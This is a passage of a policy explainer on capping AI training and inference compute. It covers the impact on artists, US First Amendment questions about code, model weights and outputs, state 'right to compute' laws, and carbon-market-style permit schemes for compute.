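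Video takes more compute because a clip contains many more tokens than a picture. Meta began training Movie Gen Video on still images of 256 tokens each and finished on high-resolution samples of 73,728 tokens. Epoch's *Compute-intensive models* estimates the compute for each stage of training with the formula C = 6ND. The still images took about 9 × 10²² FLOP, low-resolution images and video took 5.8 × 10²³, and the high-resolution stage took 9.8 × 10²³. Under the draft treaty's cap, Meta could have finished the first two stages and about a third of the last. The model would probably still have generated video, but less well.

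The estimates for newer video models are much less certain. Epoch thinks OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, because they perform better than Meta's Movie Gen, which it puts slightly below that level, and because OpenAI and Google have more compute than Meta needed. But Epoch's own table gives Movie Gen only a sixth of 10²⁵ FLOP. That figure may be too low, because the formula omits some of the work of processing very long samples. If the figure is right, a model could outperform Movie Gen and still be well below 10²⁵ FLOP.

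A compute cap would restrict art and culture more than one would expect from the figures for specialized models, because people also make art with general-purpose models. Somebody who drafts a story or illustrates a leaflet with a chatbot may be using a model like GPT-4o, which a cap at 10²⁵ would have blocked. Exempting art would also be hard. A government could exempt a model that only makes music, much as the draft treaty allows exemptions for medical technology, but exempting GPT-4o for its pictures would also permit everything else the model can do.

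Artists would lose access to the models a compute cap banned, even if the harm to art was incidental to the cap's purpose. Supporters of a cap can argue that it would be incidental, because companies train the same models for programming, office work and much else.

Whether a compute limit would restrict art and culture depends mainly on how high it is set. Villasenor cites an open letter from March 2023 that called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 60 times as much as DALL·E 2 and 400 times as much as Stable Diffusion. A pause on training runs that used more compute than GPT-4's would have affected neither image generator.

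### Training, running and owning

Villasenor's imaginary government restricts both training and use, but nearly all real proposals target training. So even under the draft treaty, an illustrator could keep using Stable Diffusion and a studio could keep using whatever video generator it had when the ban began, but neither would get the next generation of larger models.

Part of that loss would be temporary. If algorithms for video improved threefold a year, developers could match Movie Gen under the treaty's cap in less than six months. At 1.6-fold a year, it would take about 13 months. Both rates come from studies of language models, so progress in video could be faster or slower.

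A limit on inference would affect artists' daily work more directly, although one person's use is small. Movie Gen has 30 billion parameters, so at two operations per parameter per token, one pass over a high-resolution clip takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Video generators refine a clip over many passes, and fifty passes take 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A filmmaker who generated a thousand clips to find the right ones would use 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about five days on one H100 at half its peak speed. That is about 1/7,500 of the compute used to train the model. The real numbers would be higher because this calculation leaves out the same extra work as before, but a limit would still have to be very low to affect this filmmaker directly.

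An inference limit is more likely to affect artists through the companies whose services they use. A company that generated a million such clips a day would use at least 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. If a law limited its total inference or its number of chips, the company would have to ration its service or raise the price, and independent artists would compete with advertisers and film studios for the available capacity.

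Limits on owning hardware could intrude most on individuals, so Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI compute, and all non-AI compute, from regulation. In its summary of their paper, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence contrasts large data centers with the graphics chip in a PlayStation 5 and with small academic clusters. It adds that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 1 percent of advanced chips in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 chips of any kind. A rule limited to these high-end chips would exempt nearly all the equipment that artists own.

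An exemption for consumer hardware would cover the graphics card behind *Unsupervised* but not the server, which contains data-center chips. The draft treaty would permit the server as well, because its eight A100s are about as fast as two and a half H100s, far below the limit of sixteen. If governments lowered that limit in step with algorithmic progress, the server would need monitoring after about 20 months with threefold efficiency gains each year, or after almost four years with 1.6-fold gains.

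### What a cap could cost artists

It is hard to predict from existing models how much compute new art forms will need. Villasenor expects a new generation of artists and composers to use AI in extraordinarily innovative ways, and a cap based on today's needs could block some of those uses. If a government had capped training at 10²² FLOP in 2019, the limit would have seemed generous to someone thinking about AI music, since it was 45 times what MuseNet took. But less than two years later it would have blocked DALL-E, OpenAI's first system for turning a written description into a picture, and it would also have blocked Stable Diffusion.

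Developers under such a cap might have found ways to make pictures from text with less compute. Google's Imagen appeared seven weeks after DALL·E 2 and used about a twentieth as much compute, by Epoch's estimates, though even Imagen would have exceeded 10²² FLOP. Nobody can count the works that a cap prevents, so governments could give this loss too little weight as easily as artists could exaggerate it.

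Independent artists may gain the most from new tools because they can't hire an illustrator or a recording studio. *Life, Liberty, and the Right To Shitpost*, an essay in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, compares generative AI to the printing press and says it reduces the time needed to illustrate a book or mix a beat. It argues that governments should punish harmful uses, such as fraud, and leave the technology alone. That approach suits harms a court can address afterwards but is less suitable for the catastrophes that compute caps are meant to prevent.

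For small groups that train their own models, the draft treaty's approval rules could matter more than its cap. Epoch lists the company Runway and two German universities as the developers of Stable Diffusion. At the rental prices used earlier, repeating the model's final training run would cost about $35,000, which a small studio or arts foundation might afford. But the run is above 10²² FLOP, so the group would also need inspectors' approval.

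Speakers of smaller languages have a similar interest in models that large companies may not build for them. AI Singapore made its SEA-LION v3 model for Southeast Asian languages by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on another 200 billion tokens. According to *Compute-intensive models*, this took about 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, just below the level at which the treaty requires approval. Adapting an existing model could therefore remain easy, but training a comparable one from scratch might not be, since Epoch estimates that Llama 3.1 8B took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would also have banned LG's Korean and English model, EXAONE 3.5 32B, which took 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

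One could object that a cap on compute would take little from artists, because a few companies already decide which models they can use. Meta trained its video model Movie Gen on up to 6,144 H100s, which no independent artist could afford, and *Compute-intensive models* still listed it as unreleased in early 2025. Meta did release Chameleon, which can produce both text and images, but withheld the image generation.

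A legal cap on compute differs from a company's refusal to release a model. When Meta withholds a video generator, artists can use a competitor's, as they did with Google's and OpenAI's systems, but under a worldwide cap no competitor could lawfully offer one that exceeded the limit.

### What artists themselves object to

Many artists' complaints about AI concern their own work in the training data, and a compute cap would do little about that. The Bot Populi essay describes illustrators who found their pictures reappearing in AI-generated images, and voice actors whose employers ask them to sign away rights to their voices. It also accuses Spotify of filling playlists with cheap AI-generated music that displaces poorly paid musicians. It calls for creators to have more control over how AI systems use their work, a fairer share of the income and better working conditions, but it does not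 call for limits on compute.

Reason takes the opposite side but also treats copyright as the main issue. It calls lawsuits over copyrighted training data the most visible threat to expression with AI, because developers might have to pay enormous royalties or let rights holders decide how people may use a model. These two essays don't establish what most artists think, but they show that people on opposite sides of the AI art debate can both regard data as more urgent than compute.

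A cap would also allow many of the models that compete with artists. Training Stable Diffusion took a twentieth of the compute the draft treaty would permit, so a developer could train a similar model on unlicensed pictures and stay within the cap.

A compute cap could even increase the demand for artists' work. Better training data can partly make up for having less compute, so skilled writing, pictures and recordings would become more valuable to developers. Whether artists would benefit depends on who gets paid. Bot Populi points out that film studios, record labels and publishers usually own the copyrights, and that Spotify has made its AI training deals with the three largest music companies. It predicts that the musicians' share will be nominal.

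## Does the law protect a right to compute?

No U.S. court has recognized a constitutional right to use computing power as such, so a compute cap could be lawful even if it deprived artists of new tools. A cap would face a demanding test under the First Amendment only if judges treated it as a limit on speech. Existing cases suggest that a cap applied equally to all AI training would have a fair chance of being upheld. A licensing system might need procedural safeguards, and a ban on publishing research would be hard to defend. A Montana statute creates a right to compute, but it binds only state and local government.

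### How American courts review limits on speech

Courts don't strike down every law that affects speech. They first ask whether a law restricts speech at all, then decide how strictly to review it.

A content-based law restricts speech because of its subject or viewpoint. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the example of a state that bans pictures of cannabis from public service announcements. Few such laws survive in court because judges apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

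A content-neutral law regulates how, when or where people speak, regardless of what they say. A ban on televised announcements after 10 p.m. would be content-neutral. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to such laws. The law must be substantially related to an important government interest and leave people other ways to communicate, but it need not be the least restrictive option.

Courts apply a similar test to laws that regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally. Under this test, from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the burden on expression must be no greater than necessary. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War, because the government wanted the cards intact to run the draft, a purpose unrelated to his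 opinions.

The artists in John Villasenor's hypothetical, described earlier, argue that a compute cap's effect on expression would not be incidental. That is hard to establish under the O'Brien test, which depends more on the government's purpose than on how many people a law burdens. A legislature that capped compute to prevent engineered pandemics would have a purpose unrelated to art.

In two First Amendment cases from the 1980s, the Supreme Court's decision depended partly on what the law covered. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close a bookstore where prostitution took place, because the law applied to any building and the illegal activity wasn't expression. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), it struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that publications used. The first $100,000 worth each year was exempt, so only a few large newspapers paid. A compute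 cap that covered weather forecasting, drug discovery and chatbots alike would resemble the New York law, while one that covered only language models and exempted small ones would look more like the Minnesota tax.

### When code counts as speech

The leading cases on software began with encryption, which the government once controlled as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and a paper explaining it, but the law required an export license. A federal district court held that the First Amendment protected his source code, the form of a program that people write and read. In 1999 an appeals court panel agreed, though it did not extend the ruling to object code, the translated form that a machine runs. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the panel's ruling is not binding precedent.

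In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

That second point has usually decided later cases. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that code can be expressive but upheld a ban on posting the program because the ban targeted the program's function rather than its expressive content. Mark and Scher list later cases in which courts upheld restrictions on software for simulating nuclear reactions and making untraceable guns. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

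A cap on training compute limits speech less directly than any of these restrictions. Bernstein could not freely publish his program, whereas a researcher under a cap could publish a training algorithm, teach it and run it in small experiments. The cap would only prevent the researcher from running it above the limit.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms people write to train and run models. They think the First Amendment doesn't cover chips at all, and probably doesn't cover a model's parameters, or weights, because weights instruct a machine and communicate nothing between people. Scher is first author on the draft treaty described earlier, so he has a stake in its restrictions being constitutional. But he and Mark find serious obstacles to the treaty's restrictions on research.

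### Is a language model itself speech?

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia University, makes the strongest case against Mark and Scher's view of weights. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), he separates a model's algorithms from its weights. He would apply the O'Brien test to most algorithms because they are instructions for doing something, but he considers the weights to be data that represent a large body of human speech, which people have selected and arranged.

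The law protects editors who compile other people's words. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that this protection extends to social media companies that curate their users' posts. Paradis argues that developers exercise similar judgment when they choose training text. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. He concludes that any law targeting the size, development or release of language models should face strict scrutiny, and he compares such laws to a limit on the resolution of images.

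Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein object that humans don't write a model's weights and can't read them. Paradis answers that nobody can read the marks on a CD either, and that courts protect music even though it has no literal meaning. The CD comparison is imperfect because a player reproduces the recorded song, while a language model generally doesn't reproduce its training text. Paradis accepts this difference but sees no reason in current law why it should matter.

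His argument is more convincing against rules about what goes into a model than against a compute cap. A developer at the cap could still choose whether to train on Fox News or MSNBC, because the cap would limit only the amount of training. A model's size does affect what it can express, as resolution does for an image. But in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court treated New York's control of the volume of concerts in Central Park as content-neutral, although volume matters a great deal to a rock band. A general compute cap seems closer to a volume limit than to a rule about which songs to play. A court could therefore accept that language models are speech and still apply only intermediate scrutiny.

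### Are a model's answers speech?

Whether the law protects the text a model produces is a separate question. In *AI + 1A* (2026), Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argues that the First Amendment protects it on two grounds. The first is the public's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipient's rights, so Barthold argues that protection doesn't require a human speaker with rights of their own. His second ground is the editorial control companies exercise when they choose training data and decide what their models should refuse to do.

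Barthold also cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court would not let Los Angeles hold a bookseller responsible for obscene books he might not know he had. Otherwise, booksellers would have stocked fewer books to be safe, and the public would have had less to read. An opponent of compute caps could argue that they similarly leave the public with fewer models, and so fewer answers to read. But Barthold's main concern is government control over what models say, and he concedes that a state can regulate AI companies' data practices, cybersecurity and energy use. A limit on computation is more like a limit on electricity than a ban on a topic.

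Salib (2024) argues, by contrast, that AI outputs are nobody's protected speech, because no person communicates anything when a model generates text. He discusses competing theories that outputs are the protected speech of a model's programmers, or that sufficiently complex AI systems might have speech rights themselves. He considers the question urgent because effective safety laws will have to limit what AI systems may "say".

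Others reach the same conclusion with different arguments. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy stress, according to an article in Lawfare, that no human speaker knows a model's output as the model generates it. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models lack the intent to communicate. Lawfare also relays a comparison of AI text to patterns in clouds. Eugene Volokh disagrees. In an excerpt on Lawfare that quotes Salib's objection, he compares AI companies to publishers who set a newspaper's editorial direction.

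Courts have barely begun to address the issue. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. The judge was not convinced that the chatbot's words were speech and refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. The parties later settled. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect what a person creates with a language model, as they would work made with other tools, but not to give the model any rights.

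This dispute matters much more for rules about chatbots' answers than for a compute cap. Opponents of a cap lose one of their arguments if Salib is right, but even if Barthold is right, they still have to explain why a limit that applies equally to every topic should face strict scrutiny.

### Would a cap pass the tests?

Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would probably have little trouble showing an important interest. Mark and Scher note that courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important enough. The government could also point out that developers would still be allowed to train models below the cap and that people could keep using existing ones.

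Developers would reply that safety tests restrict much less than a ban. The government's best answer is that tests come only after training. That answer might be enough, since intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the least restrictive option.

Strict scrutiny would be much harder to satisfy, although national security laws sometimes pass it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop an organization from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think AI-assisted biological weapons fit this precedent well, while some courts may find the loss of human control over AI too abstract.

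Tailoring is the greater difficulty, because a narrowly tailored law can't restrict much more speech than necessary or leave much of the danger untouched. The draft treaty's cap would ban Meta's video generator but allow biological tools like AlphaFold. Courts accept some mismatch, since narrow tailoring doesn't have to be perfect.

Algorithmic progress would worsen the mismatch each year, and lowering the cap to compensate would ban more harmless models. A court that upheld a new cap might therefore be less willing to uphold it five years later.

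A challenger could argue that a rule is content-based if it treats models differently according to their subject or purpose. Examples include the lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order and the exemption for medical technology in the draft treaty. These provisions target danger more precisely. A uniform limit avoids the legal argument but restricts more harmless projects.

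### Licenses and research bans

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher classify licensing as administrative prior restraint, a milder category. If AI development counts as speech, a licensing agency would generally have to follow clear standards and decide promptly. Applicants would need access to a court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. A content-neutral rule on the time, place or manner of speech does not need these safeguards.

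The draft treaty's approval system could fail these requirements. An American court could review an American inspector's refusal, but it would have little power over the Chinese inspector, whose consent the treaty also requires. Mark and Scher also warn that if the First Amendment covers AI development, an outright ban is closer than licensing to a classic prior restraint, which courts almost never allow. In that case, the treaty's cap could be harder to defend than its approval system, even though the cap has simpler rules.

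The research restrictions described earlier would be the hardest to defend in court. Mark and Scher regard a government order against publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint. To get such an order, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

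In 1979, the government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed the decision. Mark and Scher doubt that the precedent would help the government much with AI, because everyone knew what nuclear weapons could do, whereas AI had caused no comparable destruction when they wrote in 2025.

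The Constitution protects research and publication much more strongly than it protects the operation of chips, so a government would find it harder to legally defend research restrictions meant to preserve a compute cap than to defend the cap itself.

An agency needs legal authority to impose even an otherwise lawful cap. Courts expect Congress to give clear authorization before an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation for AI licensing, because agencies could not rely on their existing general powers.

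### What companies can be made to report

Reporting thresholds are easier to defend in court. The First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech, but courts let the government require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if doing so isn't too burdensome. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in a Harvard law journal, applies this rule to cloud companies. The government could probably require them to report that a customer trained a model on a certain date with a certain amount of compute, along with the customer's name and payment details.

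A requirement to judge what a model could do is legally riskier. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to report when foreign customers train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The draft did not explain how to determine whether a model had that ability. A company would have to form an opinion about its customer's work, and Lu expects courts to review such a requirement more strictly.

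Encryption makes the problem harder because many cloud customers keep their own keys, so the provider can't see their data. Lu argues that the government would be compelling speech if it made the provider write software to break that protection, because code can express ideas and the company would have to contradict its own privacy promises. She thinks a broad requirement would fail strict scrutiny. In 2016 the FBI made a narrower demand of Apple over a single iPhone, but it got into the phone by other means before the courts settled the question.

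She draws a similar distinction under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. Usage records probably have little protection, while encrypted files probably have much more. A government can therefore demand a count of operations with the least legal risk, but that count reveals relatively little about danger.

### Montana's right to compute

Because the U.S. Constitution's protection for computing is uncertain, some state legislators want to protect it in state law. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was the first law of its kind. It declares that the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression include a right to own and use computational resources. Any government restriction that infringes those rights must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest."

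This test is strict scrutiny with an added emphasis on evidence. The act also applies it to restrictions on property, so an owner of computer hardware might invoke the test without proving that the hardware is for speech. A court could read the test as covering every restriction on lawful computing, or only those first shown to infringe a constitutional right.

The act defines "computational resources" very broadly, to include hardware, software, algorithms, networks, sensors and any other technology that helps people process information, even analog technology. A compelling interest must be "of the highest order" and impossible to achieve by less restrictive means. The act gives four examples of such interests: requiring risk policies for infrastructure that AI controls, and addressing fraud, harmful deepfakes, and nuisances from data centers. It doesn't mention catastrophic risk, but the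 list is not exhaustive.

The act's only safety duty applies when an AI system controls critical infrastructure, such as parts of the power grid, and makes or strongly influences consequential decisions. Whoever deploys the system must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognized standard. The duty begins only after deployment, and the act does not define "consequential decision."

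The act as passed does not require a shutdown mechanism or an annual risk review, although the Mackinac Center, a free-market research institute in Michigan, reports that it requires both. The bill's title once included "shutdown capabilities," but legislators replaced those words with "a risk management policy."

### The bills in other states

Supporters have tried to spread the idea through a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a nonprofit that drafts bills for state legislators. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* uses Montana's test and nearly the same definitions but omits the duty for critical infrastructure. ALEC promoted the act again in a March 2026 policy guide. In the guide, ALEC also warned that broad licensing systems could keep new companies out of the market, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial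 Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

New Hampshire came closest to following Montana. Its bill, HB 1124, had unanimous support in a House committee and passed the House on 11 March 2026. The Senate sent it to interim study on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026). Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law.

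Like Montana's act, Ohio's HB 392 would combine limits on regulation with a risk policy for critical infrastructure. In March 2026, the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* still listed the bill in a House committee. South Carolina's bill was introduced in January and went to committee. In April, *Right to Compute Explained*, a guide by State Policy Network, which supports these laws, listed both bills as introduced but not passed. A similar measure in Idaho had already failed in committee.

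### What a state right could stop

Montana's act would not stop a federal compute cap. It applies only to the state and its counties, cities and towns, and explicitly does not affect federal law. The US Constitution also places valid federal statutes and treaties above state law. If the United States joined a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose and Congress passed a law to carry it out, that law would override a conflicting right to compute in any state. First Amendment objections to research bans would remain, because the Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty can't take away constitutional rights.

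A compute cap imposed by Montana itself would probably be hard to defend under the act. The state would have to show that the cap was necessary, even though developers could avoid it by renting chips in another state, and that testing or reporting could not achieve the same aim. A simple reporting duty would be easier to defend and might not count as a restriction, since developers could still use their chips as they liked.

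It's also unclear whether the act would protect most developers from a cap, because they rent chips from cloud companies and the act covers restrictions on the use of computing by "its owner or invitees." And because the act is an ordinary statute, a later legislature could repeal it or pass a cap as an exception. A state constitutional amendment would be harder to undo, and a group of New Hampshire legislators has sought one.

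Congress could do more than these laws to prevent state compute caps. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Under such a law, a state's compute cap would probably fail even if the state had strong evidence for it.

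### The case for and against these laws

Supporters want the government to justify restrictions before it imposes them. They also see the laws as a response to the rapid growth of state regulation. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* counts more than 2,000 state bills on AI and related technologies, with over 100 enacted in 2025. It argues that many would let officials micromanage developers and give foreign rivals an advantage. Daniel Zolnikov, who sponsored Montana's bill, wanted his state to go "the opposite way of most states." Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* reports that his bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank on whose board he serves.

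Critics object that the laws limit what states and cities can regulate just as companies are racing to build large data centers. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* makes this connection, and opponents at Ohio's hearings cited the centers' water use. Montana's law lets governments act against nuisances, which could include excessive noise. A town worried about electricity prices would have a harder case, because it would have to show that its interest was of the highest order and that no milder rule would work.

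This criticism has some force because the definitions are so broad. Supporters of a right to compute often cite a person who wants to use their own computer freely, but the same definitions also protect a company with a hundred thousand chips. A narrower law could protect personal computers and small research clusters while leaving governments more room to regulate the largest facilities, where Sastry and colleagues would also concentrate compute regulation.

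## Is limiting compute like limiting carbon emissions?

Limiting compute is a lot like limiting carbon emissions if the aim is to save energy, but much less so if the aim is to prevent dangerous AI. A safety cap on compute gets weaker as algorithms become more efficient, whereas a cap on carbon dioxide still protects the climate as industry becomes more efficient, and gets easier to meet. The comparison is still useful because climate policy has produced working permit markets, several treaties and a respected scientific panel, and proposals for AI have borrowed from all of them.

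### How Europe's carbon market works

Under cap-and-trade, a government caps total emissions, issues permits that add up to the cap, and lets companies trade them. Each permit covers one tonne of carbon dioxide. Suppose a steel mill and a cement plant emit 100 tonnes each, and the government gives each of them 80 permits. Cutting emissions costs the mill €30 a tonne and the plant €120. Without trading, each cuts 20 tonnes, at a combined cost of €3,000. With trading, the mill makes the whole 40-tonne cut for €1,200, less than half the cost, and sells its 20 spare permits to the plant for, say, €75 each.

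The European Union launched its Emissions Trading System (ETS) in 2005. It covers 40 percent of the EU's emissions, and a permit cost about €79 in July 2026, according to Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026). Factories get some permits free to help them compete with foreign rivals. The free amount depends on the average emissions of the cleanest 10 percent of plants making the same product, according to SteelOrbis' *Iron and steel among main drivers of lower industrial emissions in 2025*. Dirtier plants have to buy permits for the rest of their emissions.

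Emissions in the covered sectors have halved since 2005, according to European Commission data in Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026). Recessions and subsidies for wind and solar power contributed to the decline along with the cap, and the Commission attributes part of industry's decline in 2025 to weaker construction. The market also raised €43.2 billion in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU greenhouse gas emissions fell in 2025, but nine countries lagged behind* (2026).

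However, governments issued too many permits in the first years of the EU's carbon market, and the price fell almost to zero in 2007. The EU did not begin automatically withdrawing surplus permits until 2019.

### Permits weighted by risk

Joel Christoph, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who studies tradable compute permits, proposes a similar market for large training runs in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026). A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of a model's capability to decide which runs are high-stakes, then cap the total compute for those runs in a given period. Developers would need permits for the compute they use and could trade those permits.

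The new element is a risk multiplier. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and one with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. Christoph wants random audits with escalating penalties instead of constant monitoring. Money from permit auctions could pay for auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them.

Christoph gives no figures for the multiplier, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose one permit covers 10²⁴ FLOP at a multiplier of 1. The regulator issues 20 permits and divides them equally between two developers, who each want to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP.

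| | Safer developer | Riskier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk multiplier | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Permits held | 10 | 10 |
| Permits needed | 8 | 15 |
| Surplus or shortage | 2 to sell | 5 short |
| Compute covered by one permit | 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP |

If the riskier developer buys the two spare permits, it has 12 and can train with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To train the model it wanted with 12 permits, it has to improve its safeguards until its multiplier falls to 1.2. At $1 million a permit, the full-sized run would take $15 million worth of permits at a multiplier of 1.5 and $8 million worth at 0.8. Better safeguards could therefore save this developer $7 million, which is about what renting the chips would cost at the prices used earlier. Christoph wants to create this incentive.

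Setting the multiplier would also require evaluators to make the kind of subjective judgments that Christoph wants to avoid by regulating compute rather than a model's capabilities. In this example, their judgments could raise a developer's combined bill for permits and chips from about $15 million to $22 million. They would have to make these judgments before the training run, when there is no finished model to test. Christoph compares the multiplier to banking rules that require more capital for riskier loans, and says that regulators there face the same trade-offs between measurement, gaming and enforcement.

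Trading creates a second difficulty, which carbon markets don't have. If one power station buys another's permits, the climate is no worse off. But if the safer developer bought all 20 permits, it could stay within the cap and train a single model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times as much as either developer had planned for one model. A regulator worried about the most capable model would need a separate limit on each run, which would rule out some of the trades that make permits attractive.

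Compute permits would also have few likely buyers, because only a handful of companies train the largest models. One of them could buy permits just to keep them from a rival. No single company can easily control the supply of permits in the EU's carbon market, because it includes thousands of power stations and factories.

### Permits for efficient inference

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose permits for a different purpose, which is to reduce AI companies' energy use and help universities and small companies compete with large ones. By their estimate, answering OpenAI's roughly 2.5 billion daily prompts causes about 350 tons of carbon dioxide emissions a day. Their system would cover only inference, because they think a cap that included training would be unrealistic and harm research.

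A public body would give each company a free energy allowance every year:

A = O × B × C

O is the company's output, measured as the FLOP it uses for inference, perhaps averaged over two years. B is a benchmark for the energy used per FLOP. C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the regulator could raise for a company that uses clean electricity or lower for one that broke the rules the year before. If the company uses energy E per FLOP, its allowance A lets it run F = A/E FLOP.

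A company with an output of 10²⁶ FLOP a year and an assistance factor of 1 needs only half its allowance if it uses half as much energy per FLOP as the benchmark, and it can sell the rest. If it uses 25 percent more energy per FLOP than the benchmark, it can run only 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP unless it buys more allowance. Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient companies will earn money by selling allowance to large, inefficient ones.

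In the EU, free permits come out of a fixed total. This formula has no fixed total, because a company that does more inference receives a larger allowance. Bornstein and Bedi expect companies' improvements to lower the benchmark every year and so reduce the total number of FLOP, but a lower benchmark doesn't necessarily have that effect. If the benchmark and a company's own energy use per FLOP both fall by half, the company gets half as much energy but can still run as many FLOP as before.

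Their formal result comes from a model of one company. The company chooses x, the amount of compute it uses for inference, to get the highest value of

u = −x^(−k) − ax

The first term is the model's error, which falls as the company uses more compute, and k determines how quickly. The second is the cost, with a fixed price a for each unit of compute. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Now add permits with a price b. Every unit of compute costs the company an additional b, because it must either buy a permit or give up the chance to sell one. The best choice becomes

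x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is always smaller because b is greater than zero. For example, with k = 1 and a = 0.01, a company uses 10 units if it doesn't need permits and 5 if permits are priced at 0.03.

The size of a company's allowance does not affect how much compute it uses. A company with an allowance of 8 units uses 5 and sells 3, and one with an allowance of 2 also uses 5 and buys those 3. The price per unit determines how much each company uses, so a tax of 0.03 per unit would have the same effect on compute.

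Bornstein and Bedi assume this price instead of deriving it from supply and demand. Suppose the regulator gave both companies 10 units. Each would want to sell 5 and neither would want to buy, so the price would fall to zero and both would go back to using 10. The EU had a similar problem in 2007. The model also covers a single year and leaves out saved permits, which the proposed system would allow. It treats compute purely as a way to improve performance, whereas real companies also use more compute when they get more customers.

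### Permits for chips and robots

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* applies cap-and-trade to hardware. In "Plan A", the future its authors would prefer, a group of countries agrees to limit production of AI chips and robots and auctions tradable permits. The cap would grow, though sources differ on how fast. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a forum commentary, quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year and a US allowance equivalent to 5 billion H100s in 2032. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize an interview about the plan, describe a tighter limit of twofold growth a year.

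If the amount of hardware grew fourfold a year and algorithms improved threefold, effective compute could still grow twelvefold. So the plan would slow AI development but not hold it at a fixed level.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) analyzes these permits as a tax on capital. The government would share the revenue among all citizens, so the policy would resemble a tax on chips and robots that pays for a basic income. Companies would find the tax relatively hard to evade because they would have to pay it before building.

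The plan could eventually cover ordinary computers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, it might require permits for consumer chips if production were heading towards about twice its current level. Manufacturers could avoid the permits by redesigning the chips so that nobody could use them to train AI.

### A cap or a tax?

A government that wants less of something can limit the quantity or tax it. If it knew exactly how companies would respond, it could get the same result either way. In "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared the two for a government that is unsure what the reduction will cost.

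Suppose a regulator wants companies to use 100 units of compute and expects a tax of $10 a unit to achieve that. Compute then turns out to be more valuable than expected, and at $10 companies use 130 units. Under a cap they would still use 100, but the price of a permit might rise to $16. The tax allowed 30 extra units, while the cap prevented some work that companies valued at more than $10 a unit. Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm the extra units do. Weitzman's result, for costs and harms that change steadily, is:

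Δ = σ²(c − d) / 2c²

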